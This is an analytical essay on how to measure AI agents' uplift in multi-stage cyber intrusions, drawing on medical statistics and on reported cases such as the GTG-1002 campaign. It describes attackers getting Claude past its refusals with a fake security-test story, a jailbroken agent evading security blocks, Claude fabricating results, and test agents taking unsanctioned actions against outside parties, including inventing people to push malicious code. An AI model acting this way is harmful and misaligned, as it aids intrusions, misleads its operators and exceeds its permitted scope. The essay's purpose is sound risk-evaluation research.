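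In medicine, the debate concerns the hazard ratio. This is the rate at which treated people suffer an event, such as a heart attack, divided by the rate for untreated people, counting at each moment only those who have not yet had the event. In a large trial of hormone therapy, the ratio was 1.81 in the first year and fell to about 0.70 after six years, as if a harmful treatment had become protective. Hernán argued in a 2010 commentary that selection can cause such a reversal. If the treatment harms susceptible people first, fewer of them remain in the treated group, which then looks healthier. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, agree that the people remaining in the two groups will typically not be comparable, even in a randomised trial.

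Statisticians still disagree about how much this matters in practice. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) reports that some think such problems undermine the hazard ratio, while others still regard it as a useful summary. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) simulated trials with a hidden risk factor. When that factor multiplied the risk by 25 and half the participants had it, a harmful treatment could appear protective for several years. But when fewer than 15% of participants had an event, even a factor that multiplied the risk by ten changed the yearly estimates by at most 18% on a logarithmic scale. They also point out that the ratio of 0.70 in the hormone trial was uncertain enough to be compatible with no protection.

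*A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation* gives a smaller example with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients and two moments when an event can happen. The treatment halves the odds of an event for every patient at both moments. An analyst who ignores the risk groups would get an odds ratio of 0.54 at the first moment and 0.58 at the second, so the treatment would still look clearly beneficial. Pooling patients with different risks moves the first ratio away from 0.50, and the changed mix of patients at the second moment moves that ratio further.

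The reassuring results apply mostly to trials in which few people have an event and leave the comparison. In an intrusion, an attempt leaves the comparison when it fails, and failure is common. The operator in the example loses 55% of her attempts at the first stage, and the team loses 20%. If the operator and the team both passed the first stage on at least 90% of soft targets and at least 90% of hard ones, the operator's success rate at the second stage would be between 48% and 52%, and selection would hardly matter. The problem is therefore most worrying at a stage that follows a difficult one.

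The closest medical parallel to a later stage is quality of life in a trial where some patients die. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an invented example in which 20% of patients would live with or without a drug, 40% would live only with it, 20% would live only without it, and 20% would die either way. In a randomised trial, average quality of life is 700 among treated survivors and 750 among untreated survivors, so the drug seems to make life worse. Yet it raises quality of life from 700 to 900 for the patients who would live either way. The comparison misleads because the two groups of survivors contain different kinds of patients.

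In *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002), Frangakis and Rubin proposed sorting patients this way, by what would happen to them under each treatment. They call the groups principal strata, and the three groups of targets in the table above are an example. They proposed the sorting because standard methods of adjusting for something that happens after treatment don't estimate the treatment's effect.

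Rubin refuses to give dead patients a quality of life of zero, because that would require judging how bad death is compared with illness. Measuring end-to-end success avoids this difficulty, since an attempt that fails at the first stage has clearly not reached the goal.

### One hidden cause behind every stage

The stages are partly dependent because some targets are softer than others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every attempt in a campaign succeeds if a single hidden factor is present, which happens with probability r, and every attempt fails otherwise. If evaluators test two stages in separate campaigns, each stage has a success rate of r. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the chance of passing both stages in the same campaign is r, because a campaign that passes the first is certain to pass the second.

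An AI model's willingness to help could make success at one stage depend on success at another. Suppose a model decides at the start of each campaign whether it is an authorised security test. In one campaign in ten it decides yes and completes every stage. In the other nine it refuses throughout. Evaluators who tested four stages separately would find a 10% success rate at each and multiply the rates to get 0.01%. The real chance of completing all four would be 10%, a thousand times higher.

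The hidden factor also changes how much retrying helps. If each attempt at a stage has an independent 10% chance of success and the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it completes four stages within 40 attempts 57.7% of the time. If one factor decides the whole campaign, the figure is 10%, and retrying within that campaign can't raise it.

A hidden factor also makes failed tests much weaker evidence. The limit of less than 0.003% from 40 failures at four prepared starts depended on the transport assumption, which such a factor can break. The agent's average success rate at each stage may be no higher than in the test, but its rate after a first success would be 100%. Forty failures are compatible with the factor being present in up to 7.2% of campaigns, so the chance of completing the chain could be as high as 7.2%, the same limit as from 40 failed full runs.

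Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a software result by Bishop and Povyakalo, who studied a system that fails only if every component fails. They found that if the failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no stronger guarantee than testing the whole system. The same applies to an intrusion that succeeds only if the intruder passes every stage, where passing a stage corresponds to a component failing.

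Evaluators who know only the average success rate at each stage can still calculate how far dependence could change the end-to-end rate. The chance of passing two stages can't be higher than the lower of the two rates, or lower than their sum minus 100%. For the operator alone, with rates of 45% and 50%, end-to-end success could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. For the team, with 80% and 50%, it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. These ranges include the true values of 33% and 43%, but also values that would make the team worse than the operator.

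### Publishing whole-path counts

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of attempts that began in each arm and the share of them that passed each stage. In the example, 45% of the operator's attempts and 80% of the team's gain a foothold, while 33% of the operator's and 43% of the team's reach the goal. These comparisons are fair because each one includes every target that the evaluators assigned at random. The gap narrows from 35 percentage points at the foothold to 10 at the goal, but these shares don't show why.

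Evaluators can also measure a removal effect by running whole paths instead of multiplying stage rates, but they then need another set of full runs for every combination they want to test.

This remedy requires no assumption about how the stages depend on each other, but the targets in the test must resemble those that attackers will choose, because the uplift changes with the mix of soft and hard targets. On soft targets alone, the agent raises success from 64% to 72%, a factor of 1.13. On hard targets alone, it raises success from 2% to 14%, a factor of 7. The overall factor of 1.30 applies only to an equal mix, and it understates the uplift against a bank with good security.

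### Sorting targets before the attack

If the evaluators know which targets are soft, they can report soft and hard targets separately. The stage ratios are then 1.13 and 1 on soft targets, and 7 and 1 on hard targets. Both pairs are correct, and neither shows the false harm at the second stage.

Rubin shows how well this can work when a measurement predicts both survival and the later outcome. In his invented example, quality of life before treatment completely separates the four kinds of patient, which gives the right answer. In a real trial of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, repeated lung function tests before treatment helped in the same way, although they could not separate the patients perfectly.

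The measurement has to come from before the attack. Evaluators could record how many known flaws a network has, or how many employees hold administrator rights. They should not sort targets by how many alarms went off during the run, because the agent may have caused those alarms, and sorting by them could hide harm it did. Rubin likewise notes that extra measurements taken after treatment don't help in the way earlier ones do.

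Sorting companies with inaccurate labels can mislead more than not sorting them at all. Suppose an expert labels companies soft or hard and is right 80% of the time, so that of every 1,000 companies she labels hard, 200 are soft. Working alone, the operator gains 240 footholds on these companies and reaches the goal from 144 of them, or 60%. The team gains 740 footholds and reaches the goal from 256, or 35%. The apparent harm is larger than in the unsorted data, where the rate fell from 73% to 54%. This is because the mislabeled soft companies account for most of the operator's footholds but few of the team's. Sorting works only if the targets within each group are alike in everything that affects both stages.

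### Repeating targets across arms

*Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* warns that identifying which patients would complete treatment, whichever option they received, requires untestable assumptions, because doctors can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. Evaluators with a cyber range have less of this problem because they can reset a network and attack it again in the other arm of the experiment.

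They can also correct the error from prepared starts. For each target, they run the first stage from the beginning and the second stage separately from a prepared foothold. They multiply the two success rates for each target, then average the products over all targets. This gives (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 2, or 33%, for the operator alone and (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) / 2, or 43%, for the team. Both figures are correct, and the second stage still shows no effect of the agent.

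The evaluators don't need many runs on each target if they have many targets. They can make one run of each kind on each target and count the targets where both succeeded. For the operator alone, that would be about 330 out of 1,000, because the two runs are independent once the target is fixed.

This method relies on complete resets, the transport assumption and operators who don't remember a network from an earlier run. Using several operators avoids the memory problem but makes their differences in skill another hidden factor. If the agent raises alarms, the prepared start won't include them.

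To check for alarms and poor footholds, the evaluators can have the same operator continue from both the agent's foothold and a human's, as in the hand-over experiment, but with both footholds on the same target. In the soft-and-hard example, the operator would succeed equally often from both. In the version with alarms, she would succeed from 73% of the human's footholds and 54% of the agent's.

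This comparison is possible only on targets that both can enter. On a hard target, a human needs ten attempts on average to gain one foothold, and on some targets the agent may be the only one that ever gains one. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a similar objection to principal strata, which is that a result about the cases that would survive either way may be of little use for decisions if there are few of them. Here, 400 of the 450 targets that both parties can enter are soft, so readers would learn little about well-defended companies unless the evaluators reported the hard targets separately.

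### Modelling hidden differences

If evaluators can't label or repeat the targets, they can include the hidden difference between targets in a statistical model. They might assume two kinds of target, then estimate how common each kind is and how often each arm passes each stage on that kind.

Pass-or-fail totals aren't enough to estimate such a model. With two kinds of target, it has nine unknown quantities: the share of soft targets and four success probabilities at each of the two stages. The two arms supply only four rates. Even if the evaluators assume that the agent has no effect at the second stage, seven unknowns remain. The version with identical companies and a noisy agent fits all four rates just as well, so the evaluators would have to choose between the two explanations by assumption.

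More detailed outcomes can help. Rubin shows that if quality of life follows a bell curve within each kind of patient, an analyst can partly separate the kinds by the shape of the combined curve. Even in his invented example, where the assumption is true, improvements of 100 and 200 fit the data equally well. Time taken or number of commands might be used in the same way for intrusions, but nobody has a strong reason to expect these to follow a particular curve.

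Repeated attempts provide better evidence because they reveal hidden differences between companies. Suppose the operator attacks each company twice, with a full reset in between. If all companies were alike, she would gain a foothold both times at about 20% of them (0.45 × 0.45). With soft and hard companies, she does so at 32.5%. The excess measures how much the companies differ at the first stage. The model still needs an assumption about how that difference carries over to the second stage, unless the evaluators repeat that stage too.

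### Reporting bounds

A last option is to report every value of the agent's effect that is consistent with the counts. In the example, that effect would be how much the agent changes second-stage success on targets that both parties could enter, and its true value is zero.

| Assumptions | Possible effect of the agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None beyond random assignment | −100 to +48 |
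| The agent can enter every target that the operator can | −56 to +22 |
| In addition, targets that only the agent can enter are no easier at the second stage | −20 to +22 |

The second row follows from counting. If the agent can enter everything that the operator can, the 450 targets open to both are among the team's 800. Anywhere from none to all of the other 350 could have ended in success, so the team's 430 successes would include between 80 and 430 of the 450. That is a success rate of 18% to 96%, compared with 73% for the operator alone. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the equivalent assumption that a treatment never causes the death of someone who would have lived without it, so every survivor in the untreated group would also have survived with treatment.

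Adding the assumption in the third row raises the bottom of the range to −20 points. This is the fall from 73% to 54% that misled the analyst at the start, so the simple comparison gives the most pessimistic answer these assumptions allow. The range still includes zero effect and substantial help.

Even plausible assumptions need defending. An agent might fail against a company whose staff are easy to deceive by telephone, which would break the assumption in the second row. In Rubin's example, the bounds on the drug's effect run from −200 to +200 without assumptions. Two assumptions like those in the third row narrow the bounds to between −50 and 0, but both are false in his example, and the narrower bounds exclude the true effect of +200. Evaluators who publish a narrow range should therefore print the range without assumptions next to it.

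## What intrusion records show about who did which stage

Investigators of a real intrusion can study only one sequence of events, usually from incomplete records, whereas evaluators on a cyber range can repeat an intrusion, change who does each stage and count the failures. The fullest public accounts of real intrusions come from AI companies, which can see how attackers used their models, and from security researchers who find files that attackers left exposed. These accounts often make clear who did the work, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the outcome would have changed without a particular person or AI agent.

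### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, the company's tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

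The humans first built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, they told it they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

| Phase | Agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded the model to take part |
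| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved active exploitation |
| Collecting passwords and moving through the network | Collected login details, tried them out and explored other systems | Reviewed the login details and authorised their use |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by value | Approved the final theft |
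| Documentation and hand-over | Wrote up the whole operation | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

The agent did most of the technical work in every phase after the first. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The table lists four, which are decisions on the target, the exploitation, the use of passwords and the final theft. Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators refused a request or changed the plan, so the value of these approvals is unknown.

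An analyst also couldn't treat the phases as stages to multiply together. An intrusion doesn't require documentation, and the operator's approval to exploit a flaw came partway through a phase, after the agent had tested its code. Depending on where an analyst starts "initial access", the operator authorised either the whole stage or only its second half.

If "a handful" means five, the team succeeded on 17% of its targets, with a 95% interval of 6% to 35%. Anthropic doesn't report the stage at which each of the other 25 or so attempts ended, so readers can't calculate a success rate for any single stage. Some may have failed at reconnaissance and others at exploitation, or the operators may have lost interest. Anthropic may also have ended some by banning the group's accounts, which it did over ten days as it found them.

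### The 80–90% estimate

Based on the operation's pace, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort. At the peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected a day later.) That pace is good evidence that no person chose each command, but it doesn't show which work the 80–90% covers. The summary applies the same figure to the whole campaign, which ought to include building the framework and choosing the targets. Much of that work may have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

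The full report has two examples with times:

| Task | Agent's time | Human's time | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

The ends of each range in the last column combine one party's shortest time with the other's longest. If long tasks also needed long reviews, the human share was about 3–5% in both examples, and the agent's was 95–97%. The agent's share is lower if actions are counted instead of time. The first example lists 14 actions for the agent and two for the human, which gives the agent 88%, and the second lists nine and two, which gives it 82%. There is no sign that Anthropic counted this way, but the choice of unit can change the agent's share by more than ten percentage points.

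A share of the work, whatever the unit, doesn't show how the intrusions would have gone without the agent or without the humans. The times in the log would be the same whether the group's own hackers could have breached the same targets more slowly by hand or could have breached none of them.

Some of the human work was probably necessary, even if it took little time. The agent had no targets until somebody supplied them, and it might well have refused without the cover story.

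The times are better evidence about scale. If the first example was typical, repeating it on 30 targets would take 30 to 120 hours of the agent's time but only one to five hours of the operators'. Without the agent, even people who worked as fast as it did would have to spend the full 30 to 120 hours themselves. The agent therefore quite likely let the group attack more targets than the same people could have by hand, whether or not it improved their chances against any one of them.

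### Fabricated results and outside doubts

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. According to Anthropic, it reported obtaining login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check all of its results carefully.

This is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes. Anthropic could see only the operators' use of Claude. The operators may have checked the results elsewhere, in which case the estimated human share of the time is too low. Or they may have used other software, or not checked very carefully.

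Fabrications can also distort how credit is divided between stages, especially when the agent writes the record. Suppose an agent reports obtaining administrator rights in 20 of 40 intrusions, but five of those reports are false. It reaches the server in 12 of the 15 real cases. An analyst who believes the reports would calculate success rates of 50% for privilege escalation and 60% for lateral movement, when the correct rates are 38% and 80%. End-to-end success is 30% either way, so checking the overall result would not reveal the mistake.

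Some outside researchers doubted the 80–90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the operation as a hybrid, with an AI doing tasks under human direction. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated, and noted that state-backed groups have automated their work for years. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, disagreed with the dismissive reactions. He called the attacks trivial but thought it important that the AI had largely coordinated them.

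Mitrokotsa's point about scripts matters most for credit because it changes what Claude's work should be compared with. The group used mainly standard open-source tools, so without Claude its hackers would have run those tools with whatever automation they already had, rather than typing every command by hand. If that automation could have done most of the same tasks, Claude's share of the work would still be 80–90%, but its uplift would be much smaller.

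The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected a different complaint from security practitioners. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that others could look for in their own networks. A specialist who goes by djnn objected that little in the report was verifiable. That is a good reason for caution, but not evidence that the account is false.

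Such traces would have helped confirm that the intrusions took place, but they probably would not have shown who did the work. The Stack also quotes the security company Volexity, which had concluded that another group was using language models. Volexity based this on a combination of signs, such as the pace of the campaign and some nonsensical decisions, and warned that no single piece of data can prove it. If outsiders can barely tell whether attackers used a model, they have little chance of measuring what share of the commands came from it.

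### An earlier case with VPN access

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months before the GTG-1002 account, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month. Anthropic contrasts the two cases in its November report, saying that humans directed the earlier operation and that its intrusions began with compromised VPN access, which employees use to reach a company's network from outside.

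An agent that starts with working VPN access is in the same position as the agent at the pump company after the operator supplied the password. The earlier campaign's seventeen victims therefore can't be compared with the other campaign's handful, because the earlier count begins after a difficult stage and nobody has published how many organisations the criminal tried.

The contrast between the two is also less clear than the November report suggests. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude scanned thousands of VPN connection points for weaknesses, so the agent may have helped find some of the ways in. Anthropic also credited Claude with tactical and strategic decisions, including how to penetrate networks, which data to take and how to word the ransom demands. The criminal had written down preferred methods, but Anthropic described these as only a guide.

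The criminal may have intervened often and still left many choices to the model, in which case both descriptions are true. But a reader of the August report would probably give the AI much more credit for the decisions than a reader of the November report would.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

AI companies tend to publish their most striking cases, which may not be typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It maps each account's use of Claude to techniques in ATT&CK.

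Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware and 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. The 6.5% is a share of all the accounts, including those of people who write malware for sale and never enter a network, so it doesn't show how often intruders use AI for lateral movement. To measure that, an analyst would have to divide the 54 by the number of accounts whose owners had got into a network.

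The study doesn't report how many account holders had a foothold. If 108 did, half of them used AI for lateral movement. One possible clue is that 56% of the accounts, or about 465, used AI to collect data from local computers. If those people, and nobody else, had a foothold, the share using AI for lateral movement would be 12%. It would be higher if some of them had only written a data-stealing program and not yet used it.

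Other gaps affect the figures too:

- Anthropic can see only the use of its own models. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through a network by hand, or with another company's model, appears only under malware.
- All the accounts ended in a ban. If Anthropic caught someone while they were still writing malware, it had no later stages to observe.
- The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts that Anthropic banned.
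- Using AI for a stage is not the same as passing it. The figures don't reveal how much of the malware worked or how many attempts at lateral movement succeeded.

Selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers may be giving AI more of the work in the later stages of an intrusion. Anthropic may also have become better at spotting that work. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection could explain part of a related rise in the number of risky accounts.

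GTG-1002, one of the accounts Guru and colleagues analysed, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of accounts rated as medium risk. They think it stood out because its agent linked the techniques together and chose what to do next. ATT&CK has no category for that, so even a complete list of ATT&CK techniques doesn't show who made the decisions.

### The additive risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

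Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add the components to avoid this. They give the example of an inexperienced user who means no harm but ends up with working code that could spread by itself. Multiplying would give this user a score of zero for lack of intent, even though the model has contributed something dangerous. A criminal with working malware and no known victim would also score zero. Adding gives both cases a score above zero, which is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate.

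Chances of success in a chain don't behave this way. Suppose one attacker passes three necessary stages with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and another passes each with probability 0.6. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1.8, but the first attacker can never succeed, while the second succeeds about 22% of the time. The components of the risk score also aren't probabilities or stages, so no formula could turn the score into a chance of success. Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but got into only a handful of its targets.

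The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score includes the model's contribution to harm, so help with a serious technique may raise it by definition. The difference therefore doesn't mean that AI help with lateral movement makes intrusions more likely to succeed.

### Human-directed intrusions in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still described collaboration between humans and AI as the dominant pattern in cyber operations. Later cases mostly fit it, though the human sometimes does very little.

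Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Humans generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm, since humans directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. This is a strong argument against measuring danger by the agent's share of the work.

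Anthropic defines uplift here as the additional harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but the company relies on judgement to make it, estimating, for example, that some campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Only a few of its cases include usable numbers. In one, a French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 tracked targets with the help of AI agents. This gives a rough success rate for the activist and agents together, but no baseline, because nobody knows how many of the 42 the activist could have entered alone.

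In another case, one member of a criminal group ran programs that searched 1.8 million phone apps and a large code-sharing site for passwords and access keys that developers had left exposed. These credentials provided the initial access for most of that person's confirmed breaches. The programs used an ordinary scanning tool to search, so dividing credit for initial access only between the operator and the AI agent would leave out the tool that found the credentials.

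Attackers' own files can be more informative than a company's summary. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered many such files after a lone attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. The attacker's 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions led to 5,317 commands, or about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt. This attacker therefore seems to have been much more involved than the operators of GTG-1002. But these totals don't distinguish prompts that contain a crucial idea from those that may just tell the agent to continue.

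The same attacker also broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, the attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment before asking Claude to explore the network. Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control such equipment, judged it to be an important target, and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

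This account is valuable because it identifies who chose the target and who acted, and includes a stage that failed. The summary in the OECD's public incident database, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), correctly describes the breach of the control systems as only attempted, but it attributes the planning to hackers who used AI tools and omits that the model had picked out the server.

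The attacker used OpenAI's models to analyse data and Claude for most of the technical work, so neither company's logs would record the whole division of labour.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an attack from which more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions survived. The operator chose a range of addresses to attack, put three computers off-limits and asked about some of the flaws the agent had listed. Other messages were as short as "Go on". When security software blocked the agent, it changed its approach without being told to. An analyst could go through such transcripts line by line to separate decisions from routine approval. The results of the attack are less certain, because they come largely from the agent's own reports. Malbear Labs, which found the transcripts, did not make clear whether it had checked those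 reports with the victims.

In November 2026, Google reported seeing attackers exploit flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the evidence came from an exposed server. The server held a system that could study a newly released software fix, work out the flaw, write an attack and launch it. It also held stolen data and conventional scripts for guessing passwords. The system is good evidence that an agent could do the exploitation stage by itself. But to credit the agent with a particular breach, an investigator would have to establish that it, and not one of the scripts, obtained the stolen data. A human had also set up the system and, judging by the victims it reached, was interested in French websites.

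### Agents that acted without an operator

In other incidents, no human set out to attack anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one from July 2026, when the institute was testing seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but a maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so these were failed attempts rather than a successful intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents involving their own agents.

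Counting who carried out each stage would give the agents all the credit, but humans had set the conditions. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task was impossible without going beyond its intended scope. Agents also went beyond their scope in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

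Removal effects make the shared responsibility clearer. Without internet access, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone outside. The choice of model mattered as well:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If AISI had tested only the five other models, there might have been no incident. The incident required both the open internet and the particular models, so giving each full credit would count the same actions twice.

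Unlike most attackers' records, the records of this incident include a complete count of runs in which nothing went wrong. But the 122 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a fair description of what Mythos 5 did that week, but a poor estimate of how often it would start such behaviour without another agent's help.

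### What a record would need

An investigator who wants to divide credit by cause needs more than a complete list of commands.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failures, and why each one ended | Success rates that aren't based only on successful intrusions |
| When the attacker entered and left each stage, with the result checked | A success probability for each stage, free of fabricated results |
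| Who chose each step and who carried it out | Separating direction from labour |
| What the agent started with, such as passwords, instructions and tools | Credit for whoever set the conditions |
| Comparable attempts without AI | An estimate of uplift |

A database that leaves out failed intrusions can make agents look better than people at gaining initial access when they are actually worse. Suppose it lists 40 successful intrusions, and agents gained the initial access in 30 of them and people in 10. If agents had tried 3,000 networks and people only 100, the agents succeeded 1% of the time and the people 10%.

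Few public counts include failures, but Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). That is a success rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 99%. The true rate is probably lower, since people are less likely to notice an attack that fails early.

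Usually, no single organisation can fill in the other entries either. The AI company has the prompts and the agent's commands, but can't see what the operator did by hand. The victim can check whether a stage succeeded, but may not be able to tell whether the operator or the agent issued a command. The two would have to match their logs by time, and if the attacker used models from several companies, all of those companies would have to take part.

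The comparison without AI is the hardest to get, because it has to come from other intrusions. When a company bans a group's accounts, the group has to continue without that model, and investigators could compare its success before and after the ban. But in the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic also warned affected organisations and the authorities, so a drop in success might have come from better defence. The group could also have switched to another model, in which case the comparison would understate how much AI in general contributed.

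Investigators would also need a lot of data. If a group breached 10% of its targets without an agent and 20% with one, investigators would need about 200 targets attacked each way for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets in total. A more practical option is to rebuild a victim's network on a cyber range and have skilled operators attack it with and without the agent. These operators would not be the original attackers, but investigators would have a record of their failures.
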